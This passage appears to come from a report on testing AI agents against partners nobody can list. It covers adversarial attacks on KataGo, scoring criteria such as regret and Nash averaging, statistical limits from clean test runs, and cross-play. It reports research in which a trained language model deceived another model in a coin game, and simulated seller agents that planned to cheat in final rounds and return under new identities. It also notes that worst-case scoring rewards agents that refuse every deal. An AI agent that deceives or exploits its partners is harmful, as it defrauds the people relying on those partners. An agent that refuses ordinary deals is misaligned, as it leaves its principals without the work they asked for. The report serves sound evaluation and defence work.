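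The defences made attacks harder. One newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 positions per move, but 4% at 4,096. The hardening also weakened the program, and the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened version.

For testing before release, the results against old adversaries matter as much as those in the table. With a modest amount of search, the program from the nine rounds usually beat every adversary it had trained against. A developer that tested it only against those adversaries would have concluded that the problem was solved. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but each new search for an attack still found one that worked.

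### Why the adversary loses to amateurs

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to most amateur Go players because its skill is almost entirely specific to KataGo. It spends many moves preparing a ring, and these moves help it only if the opponent overlooks the danger. An amateur can capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the ring is in trouble.

Strength here is *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues found this cycle at the top of the skill range, which makes it a clear exception to an earlier argument they cite, that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve.

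Rating systems have no room for such a loop. The Elo system gives each player a single number R and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win rate of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 rating points above KataGo. KataGo is rated above the professionals, the professionals are rated above the amateurs, and the amateurs would have to be rated above the adversary. No set of ratings can meet all these conditions, because the differences around a loop must add up to zero and here they are all positive.

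A server would still give the adversary a rating, but that rating would depend on its opponents. The adversary would look weak if it played mostly amateurs and very strong if it played mostly KataGo. KataGo's own rating would barely change if the adversary turned up once in 10,000 games. A tester who chose the highest-rated partners available, assuming that an agent that can handle them can also handle weaker ones, would probably leave out the one partner the agent fails against.

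### From games to language-model agents

Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a setting that favours the defender. The program is far better than any human, each turn offers a limited set of legal moves, and training already pits it against an opponent playing to win. Partners of an agent that reads free text can try many more inputs. However, the agent cannot exceed a limit that the payment system enforces, whatever a partner says, so the argument applies mainly to properties that depend on the model's judgement, such as whether it accepts a bad price or believes a false claim.

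The closest parallel with language models is in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). It uses a game in which two players divide coins over several rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to take. The pair earns most if both are honest and the coins go to whoever values them more.

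Piche and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to maximise its own earnings against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, running at low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more at the large model's expense. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the large model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano went the same way. Both targets are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method carries over to other targets than that it would work against today's best agents.

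The same training failed against an agent that Piche and colleagues had taught to reciprocate, cooperating with cooperative partners and retaliating against greedy ones. A new opponent earned the most by cooperating with this agent, and over eight runs opponents learned to do so. The teaching method is not yet dependable, because two of its eight runs produced greedy agents instead. But the result shows that an agent can resist a partner trained to exploit it, at least in a small game.

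More recent security tests show the same gap between ordinary partners and partners that search for weaknesses. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an untrained attacker model never succeeded against two GPT-5.6 models, but trained attackers succeeded in all four groups of tasks. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) reports that some defences for customer-service agents consistently outperformed others with ordinary simulated users, but a strategic user broke through even the best one more than 80% of the time within four attempts.

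### Four objections

Go and the robot contests are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Deceiving a partner can also be advantageous when a game is not zero-sum, as in the coin game, although trading partners usually both gain from a deal and so have less reason to look for ways of harming each other. In theory, defending is easier in zero-sum games. A two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves always has a strategy that no opponent can exploit, even if nobody can compute it for Go. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for this reason, since in a shared task such as driving even the best policy may be exploitable. For example, if a driver brakes for everybody, others who notice this can save time at that driver's expense.

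A more practical objection is that finding such an attack can take too many queries. The attack on KataGo needed thousands of GPU-days and unlimited use of a copy. A company that offers its agent only as an online service can charge for access, limit it and block partners that behave oddly. These measures are a serious obstacle, but an attacker that gets past them once can reuse what it finds. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that run over several messages, replayed 62 successful attacks. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the same target and in 12% against other targets. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attack on one widely sold agent may therefore work on many copies of it, but whether it will work on a competitor's product is hard to predict.

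The third objection is that most partners will never search for flaws. KataGo's history supports this, as its many users went years without exploiting the ring. However, a search need not be hostile. A vendor that trains its seller's agent to earn more from popular buyer's agents is doing what Piche and colleagues did, and it may never learn that part of the extra profit comes from a flaw in one of those agents.

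Some agents also look for weaknesses unprompted. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which all the sellers planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them, although nobody had told them to cheat. Researchers also detected plans to return under a new identity at a rate of 63%. These figures measure what the sellers intended, which may differ from what they would have achieved.

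Even crude pressure, chosen without any search, can make an agent do badly. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers prompted, for instance, to beg or insult. With one such seller, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort gained almost nothing from the trade, while a smaller model trained specifically to negotiate kept a clear surplus.

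A frozen language model can still be vulnerable to one partner even if it can notice in the middle of a conversation that something is wrong. Its way of adapting is part of π, so an attacker can search for conversations in which it adapts badly or not at all. In Anthropic's experiment, some models were good at noticing that scouts were lying, but those scouts followed a script and had not trained against the listener. KataGo, a frozen Go program, also evaluates the position afresh at every move, and it was still vulnerable. In the coin game, both players saw each other's hands and proposals after every round, so GPT-OSS-120B had evidence of the deception available.

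If an agent also learns between conversations, its partners may be able to steer what it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model to influence another's learning in simple repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, but the trained "shaper" led its opponent into outcomes that favoured the shaper. Both players used a model with 2 billion parameters and had only two moves. The opponent learned through weight updates after each game, so the result is weak evidence about adaptation within a conversation.

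### Where matters stand in 2026

No defence published for a Go program since the work of Tseng and colleagues appears to have withstood a newly trained adversary. They mention one other design from 2024, combining a convolutional network with a transformer, which was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, but finding each attack would have to take less computing. In their nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side.

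Results from a smaller game are more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by self-play. Researchers froze Solly at different stages of training and trained opponents to exploit those versions. More self-play made Solly considerably harder to exploit, but opponents still gained about 0.25 units per round against later versions, compared with about 1 unit against an early version.

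No study of language-model agents is as deep as the one on KataGo. None has spent thousands of GPU-days searching for strategies that defeat a leading model in ordinary dealings such as purchases, so it is unknown how often such a search would succeed or what it would cost.

A developer can run this search itself before release, with better access to its own agent than outsiders have. It can train an opponent, as in the Go studies, or look directly for situations that the agent handles badly. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which takes the second approach and is faster than training an opponent. If the search succeeds, the developer knows that its agent's worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the rate it found. A failed search does not rule out a much higher worst-case rate, because another method or a larger budget might have found what this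 one missed.

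## Scoring an agent over partners nobody can list

Suppose a developer has three versions of a buyer's agent and can release only one. Each does best with a different kind of seller, and the developer doesn't know which sellers the agent will meet. To choose a version, the developer needs a rule for combining the test results with individual sellers into one score, and three reasonable rules can each give a different version the highest score.

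### Three criteria and one example

The trusting agent pays in advance and believes what sellers report. The guarded agent pays on delivery and checks claims, which takes time and loses some discounts. The refusing agent turns down every deal. The developer tests all three with a cooperative seller, a tough seller that bargains hard but honestly, and a malicious seller that takes the money and ships nothing. As before, u(π, σ) is the expected payoff of agent π with partner σ, measured here in thousands of dollars per deal.

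| Agent | Cooperative | Tough | Malicious | Worst score | Expected score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10 | 4 | −20 | −20 | 9.16 | 20 |
| Guarded | 7 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 6.73 | 3 |
| Refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The *worst-case* criterion scores each agent by its result with its worst partner:

W(π) = min over σ of u(π, σ)

By this measure the refusing agent is best, because it never loses anything.

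The *expected-score* criterion weights each partner by its frequency p(σ):

E(π) = Σ p(σ) · u(π, σ)

If 90% of sellers are cooperative, 9% are tough and 1% are malicious, the trusting agent scores 9 + 0.36 − 0.20 = 9.16, which is higher than the guarded agent's score.

Regret is the gap between an agent's result with a partner and the best result that any agent under comparison gets with that partner. The *minimax-regret* criterion favours the agent whose largest regret is smallest:

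R(π) = max over σ of [max over π′ of u(π′, σ) − u(π, σ)]

The best results with the three sellers are 10, 5 and 0. The guarded agent falls short of them by 3, 0 and 2, so its largest regret is 3. It ranks first because the trusting agent falls short by 20 with the malicious seller, and the refusing agent falls short by 10 with the cooperative one.

### Why the worst case favours inaction

An agent that does nothing cannot be cheated, so worst-case scoring tends to favour useless agents. In the example, the refusing agent would still have the better worst-case score if the guarded agent earned 7,000 with the cooperative seller instead of 7.

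This happens because the example gives refusal a score of zero. In the booked-up clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated, an agent that refused to deal with the other callers' agents could leave an urgent patient without an appointment. If that outcome scores −15, refusal is no longer the safe choice. A tester who uses the worst case therefore has to work out how much refusal would harm the principal, because a score of zero is often too high.

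Worst-case scores can also fail to distinguish between agents. Suppose a seller reports every buyer in the marketplace for fraud, whatever the buyer does, and each buyer loses 25 as a result. All three agents now have a worst score of −25. Regret avoids this problem because no agent could have done better with that seller, so each agent's regret with it is zero.

A tester can take an agent's minimum score only over partners that somebody has built or found, so its true worst-case score may be much lower than the measured one, as it was for KataGo.

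### Expected scores depend on who is counted

Expected scores give weight to ordinary dealings, which make up most of an agent's work, but they require frequencies that the developer usually doesn't have. The developer can still work out how wrong its estimates could be before the choice of agent changes. If we leave out the tough seller and call the share of malicious sellers q, the trusting agent scores 10 − 30q and the guarded agent 7 − 9q. The trusting agent scores higher as long as q is below 1/7, or about 14%. A developer unsure whether the true share is 1% or 3% can therefore still choose between the agents, but one that cannot rule out 20% doesn't know which would score higher. Publishing the scores for each partner separately would let deployers do the same calculation with their own estimates.

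When testers don't know how common each kind of partner will be, they often give every partner in the test set equal weight. The score then depends on how many versions of each kind the set happens to contain. With one seller of each kind, the trusting agent averages −2 and the guarded agent 3.33. Adding six near-copies of the cooperative seller changes the averages to 6.0 and 5.8, so the trusting agent now scores higher, even though the added sellers provide no new information about either agent.

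*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows the same effect with three agents that form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each beats the next about 99% of the time, so all three should get the same rating. But if a second copy of one agent enters the tournament, uniform averaging raises the rating of the agent that beats it and lowers the rating of the agent that loses to it.

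Their remedy is *Nash averaging*, which takes the weights from a game between two imaginary players. One player chooses a mix of agents to make the score high, and the other chooses a mix of partners or tasks to make it low. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its mix, and the second player's mix gives the weights for the average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Exact copies then share the weight that one of them would have had alone, so adding copies doesn't change any ratings.

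Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best programs. They conclude that the programs had appeared superhuman because the selection of games suited them.

Nash averaging is less helpful for choosing among the three buyer's agents. With the raw scores, it gives the malicious seller about 74% of the weight, the tough seller 16% and the cooperative seller 10%. The guarded and refusing agents tie at zero, and the trusting agent gets about −13. But Balduzzi and colleagues first rescaled the scores for each Atari game to run from 0 to 1, because the games used different units. If a tester rescales the scores for each seller in the same way, the weights change to 75% cooperative and 25% malicious, and the trusting and guarded agents tie for first. Rescaling makes a loss of 20 to a fraudster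 count no more than a missed profit of 10.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is adversarial and takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the rating may depend on very few tasks, and that a method that ignores copies leaves no way to mark some tasks as more important. This would matter in a marketplace where a thousand suppliers run the same selling agent. The copies are redundant for finding new kinds of failure, but they are most of the partners the buyer's agent will meet.

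Nash averaging also assumes that one side's gain is the other side's loss, which is rarely true of purchases. Later methods extended it to games with many players and shared interests, but according to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), one of them, payoff ratings, no longer guarantees that adding copies won't change the ratings.

### Regret and the secret phrase

Minimax regret doesn't require knowing how common each type of partner is, and it doesn't reward inaction, since the refusing agent incurs regret for every good deal it misses. But the result depends on which agents are compared. Suppose the developer adds a version that prepays a year's orders. It earns 30 with the cooperative seller and nothing with the tough one, and it loses 60 to the malicious one. Nobody would release it, but it raises the best result with the cooperative seller from 10 to 30, so the guarded agent's largest regret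 grows from 3 to 23. The trusting agent's largest regret stays at 20, so it now ranks first.

A tester could avoid this dependence by comparing the agent with every possible agent, including ones nobody has built, but this would penalize the agent for not knowing things it had no way to learn. For example, a seller might offer a deal worth 10 only to buyers whose first message contains a secret phrase, and ignore everyone else. Some possible agent opens with that phrase, so an agent that doesn't know it has a regret of 10. Once the test includes this seller, the guarded and refusing agents both have a largest regret of 10, and the criterion no longer distinguishes a useful agent from a useless one.

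Learning during the interaction doesn't help. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) prove this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* for a learner that plays many rounds and sees only its own losses. Any learner must take some first action y with a probability p above zero. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In each later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner can't change its first action after it observes a loss, so its expected loss grows in proportion to p times the number of rounds, even though it would have lost nothing by always playing some other action.

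Arora and colleagues call the gap in this comparison *policy regret*, because it accounts for how the partner would have reacted to a different policy. The standard definition of regret in online learning measures what another action would have earned at each step if the partner's past reactions had stayed the same. The learner in their proof has zero regret by that definition. A tester makes the same mistake by checking only whether a different reply at each point in the log of a failed negotiation would have done better. To measure policy regret, the tester has to run another agent with the same partner from the beginning.

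If the partner remembers only the last m moves, learning becomes possible again. The learner can repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds, so that most of the batch reflects that action alone, and then learn from the batch's average. With a fixed set of actions, the resulting upper bound on policy regret per round falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3) over T rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

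Partners with long memories can be ordinary. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe two partners that an agent cannot tell apart at the start. The first gives the agent 2 points per round as long as it always plays action A, but if the agent plays B even once, the partner switches permanently to a cautious action that gives only 1. The second does the same with A and B exchanged. No agent can earn 2 with both. The best it can do is choose A or B at random and stick with it, which yields an average of 1.5 with each partner and a regret of 0.5. Loftin and Oliehoek think it reasonable to imagine an agent that retreats to a safe strategy when its partner's first moves are unexpected. A seller's agent that blocks a buyer after one badly formed order would be an example.

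A stronger result covers partners that always forgive eventually, meaning that an agent can commit to any fixed action at any time and still get that action's normal long-run payoff. In some games, every learning method provably does worse than the best fixed action with at least one such partner. This is because the partner can keep lengthening the time it needs before it settles down, so the agent never learns how long it would have to wait.

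In practice, the tester can measure regret against a published list of existing agents that had no advance knowledge of the partner. The score is then only as meaningful as the list, and a new agent can change the ranking, as the prepaying agent did.

### Compromises between the criteria

An agent doesn't have to treat all partners alike. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set different standards for different partners in a repeated game:

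- *Targeted optimality*: with any partner from a class chosen in advance, the agent's average payoff comes within ε of the best possible against that partner.
- *Compatibility*: in self-play, the average payoff comes within ε of what the agent gets in the least favourable efficient equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- *Safety*: with any partner at all, the average payoff comes within ε of the security value, the most that a player can guarantee alone.

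The agent must reach these averages with probability at least 1 − δ after a limited number of rounds. Since the developer chooses the target class, it can leave out partners with secret phrases, and the agent still has a guaranteed minimum if it meets one.

None of the three buyer's agents meets these criteria if the target class consists of the cooperative and tough sellers. To meet them, an agent would need average payoffs close to 10 with the cooperative seller, 5 with the tough one and 0 with the malicious one. An agent that started cautiously, identified the seller and then adapted might manage this over a long relationship.

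In outline, Powers and Shoham's algorithm begins with a bold strategy that pushes the opponent to give way, observes how the opponent behaves, and then settles on a strategy. If its average payoff later drops below the security value, it falls back on the strategy that guarantees that value. In a tournament with many kinds of game and 200,000 rounds per match, it earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself, and it came a close second in self-play. However, it tended to give way to bullying opponents.

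The proof covers only a target class of stationary opponents, which choose their moves from the same distribution in every round regardless of past play. The required number of rounds grows with (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the largest difference between payoffs. Halving the permitted shortfall ε therefore takes eight times as many rounds. A purchase completed in a dozen messages ends long before the guarantee applies, though a buyer's agent that trades with the same supplier every day for years might come closer.

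*Tail averages* offer a compromise for single encounters. Instead of the average over all outcomes or the single worst one, the tester takes the average over the worst share α of outcomes. Finance uses this measure under the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk. With the original frequencies, the worst 5% of the trusting agent's deals consist of the 1% with the malicious seller and another 4% with the tough one:

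(0.01 × (−20) + 0.04 × 4) / 0.05 = −0.8

The guarded agent's tail average is 3.6 and the refusing agent's is 0, so the guarded agent wins. It wins for any α between 1.4% and 19%. Below that range the refusing agent wins, as it does under the worst-case criterion, and above it the trusting agent wins, as it does under the expected score.

Choosing α makes explicit how much weight bad outcomes should get. But a tail average still depends on how often each type of partner occurs, including the rarest types, for which there is the least data. There is a 5% chance that a random sample of 300 sellers includes no malicious ones, which would make the trusting agent's tail average look excellent.

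### Training for the least favourable mix of partners

Developers can also use these criteria to build an agent. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) use them to build agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior arrangement. Their minimax-Bayes method alternates between improving the agent's performance with the current mix of partners and shifting the mix towards the partners with which the agent does worst. "Worst" can mean either the lowest score or the largest regret.

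Villin and colleagues first tried their approach on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The researchers trained agents with nine partners, including one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move, then tested the agents with 512 variations on those partners. They compared their two methods with training on an equal mix of partners and with self-play.

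| Training method | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable mix, by score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Least favourable mix, by regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal mix | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| None (random moves) | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

The agent trained on the lowest score had the best worst-case result because it defected most of the time. Its training had concentrated on the partner that always defects, so it had rarely encountered cooperation and hadn't learned how to respond to it, which explains its large regret. Villin and colleagues suggest that an equally safe agent with less regret should be possible. The results also give reason for caution about self-play, because an agent that moved at random did better on all three measures than the one trained with copies of itself.

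The second experiment used a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Villin and colleagues trained two separate groups of ten partners that varied in selfishness and caution, and kept one group hidden for the test. With the hidden partners, training on the lowest score gave an average of 196 points and a worst result of 66. Regret training had a lower average, 172, but nearly the same worst result, 65. An equal mix averaged 151 with a worst result of 34, and self-play averaged 117 with a worst result of 7.

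Surprisingly, the equal mix scored lower than the shifting mix even on the average with its own training partners (210 against 267), which was exactly what it had trained for. Villin and colleagues think the shifting mix may act like a curriculum by giving the agent more practice where it is weak. If so, part of the advantage comes from faster learning within a fixed amount of training, and longer training on an equal mix might reduce it. Each method had only three training runs.

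Regret training requires the developer to know the best achievable score with every partner, and a tester who measures regret needs the same scores. In the cooking game, this meant training a separate agent for each partner. Those agents were only approximately optimal, which may explain why regret training did less well there.

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners. If every real partner behaves within a distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst score falls by less than

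ε · T² · ρ / 2

where T is the number of rounds and ρ is the largest payoff per round. This sounds useful for a developer that cannot list its agent's partners, but the numbers are discouraging. In the prisoner's dilemma, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and ρ was 5, so the formula permits a drop of 11.25 in a game where nobody can earn more than 15. The agent's worst score didn't actually drop at all. Since the permitted drop grows with the square of T, the guarantee is emptier still for long conversations.

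Preparing for every possible mix is very cautious, because the least favourable mix may consist entirely of the worst partner. A developer with rough estimates can restrict the mixes to a plausible range. If all sellers are either cooperative or malicious, and at most 10% are malicious, the trusting agent's lowest expected score is 7 and the guarded agent's is 6.1. If up to 20% could be malicious, the lowest expected scores are 4 and 5.2, and the guarded agent is the better choice.

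Within such a range, the developer's choice of criterion may matter less. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) compared teams trained to limit regret with teams trained for the worst case, against opponents of uncertain type. The experiment found no clear difference in their largest regret, though with 24 blocks of trials it could easily have missed a small one. The worst-case teams had a better worst payoff against one of three opponents, and the regret teams had a better average payoff against another.

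### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent deals once with each of 300 randomly drawn partners and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 1% and smaller at any higher rate. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

The general formula for N clean runs at confidence 1 − δ is

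p_max = 1 − δ^(1/N)

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies this formula to agents trained by reinforcement learning and calculates that 45 clean episodes are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the formula comes close to 3/N, which medical researchers call the rule of three. One failure raises the number of partners needed to support the same 1% limit from 300 to about 470.

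In drug trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that nobody has observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that a trial without such events doesn't show that the drug never causes them. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same applies to tests of agents. If a test logs only payments, a run in which a seller's agent obtains confidential data is recorded as harmless.

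The limit also applies only to the population from which the tester drew the partners. Three hundred sellers from one marketplace reveal little about sellers in another, and the mix in the same marketplace will change after release. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can be applied to subgroups of patients. It can also be applied to subgroups of partners, but the limit is higher because each subgroup is smaller. If 60 of the 300 sellers were transport companies, the limit for transport companies is about 5%.

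Drawing partners at random is the hardest condition to meet. If a developer writes 30 test sellers and runs each ten times without a failure, the 300 runs are good evidence about those sellers, but the limit for the wider population is closer to 10% because only 30 partners were tested. Even 300 sellers from different companies may share a few underlying models and so all fail to expose the same weakness. The limit also applies only to the average over partners, so it doesn't rule out a rare partner with which the agent nearly always fails.

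An agent that fails in one deal out of 1,000 will probably have a clean record with 300 test partners, but if its copies then make 100,000 purchases a month, about 100 will go wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict such failures without running more tests. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and the resulting forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover a new kind of partner.

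When a test does reveal failures, the tester can estimate how often further runs will show a new kind. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. If 300 runs turned up four such kinds, then roughly 4/300, or 1.3%, of further runs will show a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this share that stays valid however long the tester continues. It checks the limit in simulations that draw 3,000 sessions at a time from 4,961 recorded ones. The true share is known there because the full population of sessions is known, but a developer with unknown partners doesn't have that population.

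A developer that publishes a limit should therefore publish the population with it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates limits on the risk from agents that attempt tasks in several steps, similarly states its assumptions next to each result and presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as a conditional calculation rather than a finding about the systems themselves.

### Matching the criterion to the harm

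Expected scores suit losses that are small, frequent and recoverable. A company that makes 10,000 purchases a year can absorb a few bad ones, and it would lose more with an agent that avoided them all by refusing good deals. Regret is better suited to a new marketplace where nobody knows how common each kind of partner is and lost business matters as well as fraud. Villin and colleagues recommend scoring by the worst case when a result below some threshold must be avoided above all else, and they give deaths in surgery as their example.

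Averaging scores is a poor way to account for irreversible harm. With 1% malicious sellers, the trusting agent has the best expected score until its loss to them exceeds 263, about 13 times the original figure. If that loss represents a leak of patients' medical records, choosing an agent by expected score can mean accepting leaks in exchange for better discounts. The patients, who don't receive the discounts, would probably disagree with that choice.

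Long-run averages are even less suitable. An agent that loses 20 in the first round can still satisfy Powers and Shoham's safety criterion, because the loss averages only 0.02 per round over 1,000 rounds. This is reasonable for money, which the agent can earn back in later deals, but not for leaked records, which can't be made private again.

For such harms, the developer can set a limit first and then compare the agents that meet it. Suppose it rules out any agent that can lose more than 5 with a known partner, which excludes the trusting agent. Of the remaining two, the guarded agent has the higher expected score, 6.73 against 0, so the developer can avoid the worst losses without releasing an agent that does nothing. If even the guarded agent's loss of 2 involved irreversible harm, only the refusing agent would be left, and the developer should then redesign the agent or keep it out of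 that marketplace.

Tests alone can rarely show that an agent respects a strict limit. If a developer accepts at most one leak in a million deals, it needs about three million leak-free runs with independently drawn partners to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit. Even then, the result applies only to the population those partners were drawn from. A safeguard outside the model, like the separate program that holds back card details, works whichever partners the agent meets. The developer can then use the partner tests to choose among agents that all have this safeguard.

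## Testing an agent with partners it has never met

Every way of scoring an agent requires running it with partners, so a developer that cannot list its agent's future partners still has to find or build test partners. A *partner-agnostic stress test* exposes the agent to a wide range of partner behavior without assuming which partners it will meet after release. The test's value depends mostly on how the tester chooses the test partners.

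### Building the test

The tester first chooses the situations, which for the procurement agent might be a quick purchase, a negotiation that lasts for days, a sale in which a third agent handles the payment, and a faulty delivery. Each situation has to make the agent depend on its partner, because otherwise even a poor agent will pass. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this when they used *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, to compare training methods in the game where two cooks share a kitchen. The methods performed similarly in two commonly used kitchens, where even plain self-play did well. They differed more when the cooks had to pass ingredients in both directions or prepare several recipes.

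The tester then builds or borrows partners of several types, with more than one of each, such as slow sellers, sellers that change their terms and sellers that misread orders. People who don't work on the agent should keep some of these partners hidden from its developer, including a few whole types. Otherwise the developer can repair the agent for the partners in the test and leave it weak against others, as happened with the hardened Go program. Once the developer has seen results with the hidden partners and adjusted the agent, the tester needs new ones.

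The next step is cross-play, in which the agent meets every partner in every situation. With four situations, ten partner types, five partners of each type and 20 runs per combination, this takes 4,000 runs. The repetition is necessary because many uses depend on an agent succeeding consistently across repeated trials, as Reid and colleagues point out.

Finally, the tester reports results by partner type as well as on average. If the agent fails in half its runs with slow sellers and never with the other nine types, its average failure rate is 5%, but a deployer that buys only from slow sellers would see half its purchases fail.

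### Why self-play hides a clash of conventions

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent exchange a price as a single number, which may or may not include tax. If both agents use the same convention, they earn 10 points; otherwise they get nothing. An agent trained in self-play settles on one convention, more or less by chance, and then earns 10 with its copy every time. Agents trained separately by two developers will settle on the same convention only half the time, so their average score in cross-play is 5.

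Researchers study two versions of this problem. *Ad hoc teamwork*, which Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and Rosenschein introduced in 2010, is the problem of how an agent can quickly learn to cooperate with agents or people it has never met. The agent may watch its partner and adapt, but the partner can be of any kind. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study *zero-shot coordination*, in which the agent's strategy must work immediately, without time to adapt, but only with partners whose developers were also preparing for unfamiliar partners. A purchase over A2A is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because the seller's developer may not have prepared for unfamiliar partners, but the buyer's agent can at least ask questions, such as whether a price includes tax.

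Hu and colleagues illustrate zero-shot coordination with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers and matches a stranger trained the same way one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

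Their training method, *other-play*, finds this lever. It chooses the strategy π that maximises

E over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here J is the expected joint score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers with the same reward. The agent trains with a copy of itself that may have made such arbitrary choices differently. In the tax game, both conventions are equally good, so other-play can't raise the average above 5. Adding a third option that stood out, such as an itemised price, would help even if it cost slightly more.

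Hu and colleagues measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or number. For each training method, the researchers trained 12 agents that differed only in network design and random seed, and every pair played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
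|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with practice in judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

A tester who looked only at self-play would consider the four methods equivalent. With the base method, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

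Other-play relies on the developer knowing which parts of a game are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues' argument that it is the best choice also assumes that the players share no labels for their options. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) defines this condition precisely. Agents built on language models do share labels because they learned from much the same text. Their conventions are probably less arbitrary than those of the Hanabi agents, though two vendors can still give their agents different rules about tax.

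### Choosing partners by what they demand

A tester can easily write 50 sellers with different names, tones and favourite phrases that all reward the same behaviour from the buyer. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) propose a stricter idea of variety in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. The *best response* to a partner is the behaviour that scores highest with that partner. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any member would leave some partner without one. For each member of the minimum coverage set, a good set of test partners should include at least one partner to which that member is the best response.

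If the three buyer's agents compared earlier were the only possible ones, they would form such a set, because each does best with a different one of the three sellers. A second cooperative seller with a ruder tone would add nothing.

Since nobody can check every possible agent, Rahman and colleagues approximate the set. They train several agents πᵢ together with several partners σᵢ, and require for every i and every other j that

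u(πᵢ, σᵢ) ≥ u(πⱼ, σᵢ) + τ and u(πᵢ, σᵢ) ≥ u(πᵢ, σⱼ) + τ

where τ is a small positive number. The first condition means that each partner calls for a different agent from the rest. The second means that each agent does best with its own partner, which prevents near-duplicates.

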